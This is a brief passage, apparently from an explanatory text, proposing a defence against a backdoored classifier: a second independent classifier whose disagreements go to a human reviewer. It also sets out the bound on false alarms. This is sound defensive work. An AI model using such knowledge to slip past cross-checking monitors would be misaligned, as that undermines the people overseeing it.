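The backdoor in the running example only produces wrong answers, and none of these measures prevents those. An operator could run a second classifier from an unrelated source and send disagreements to a person. (This is an original suggestion.) If each classifier is right 95% of the time, they disagree on at most 10% of ordinary inputs. The second classifier would expose the backdoor whenever it classifies a triggered input correctly, so the attacker would need to fool both models with the same input.
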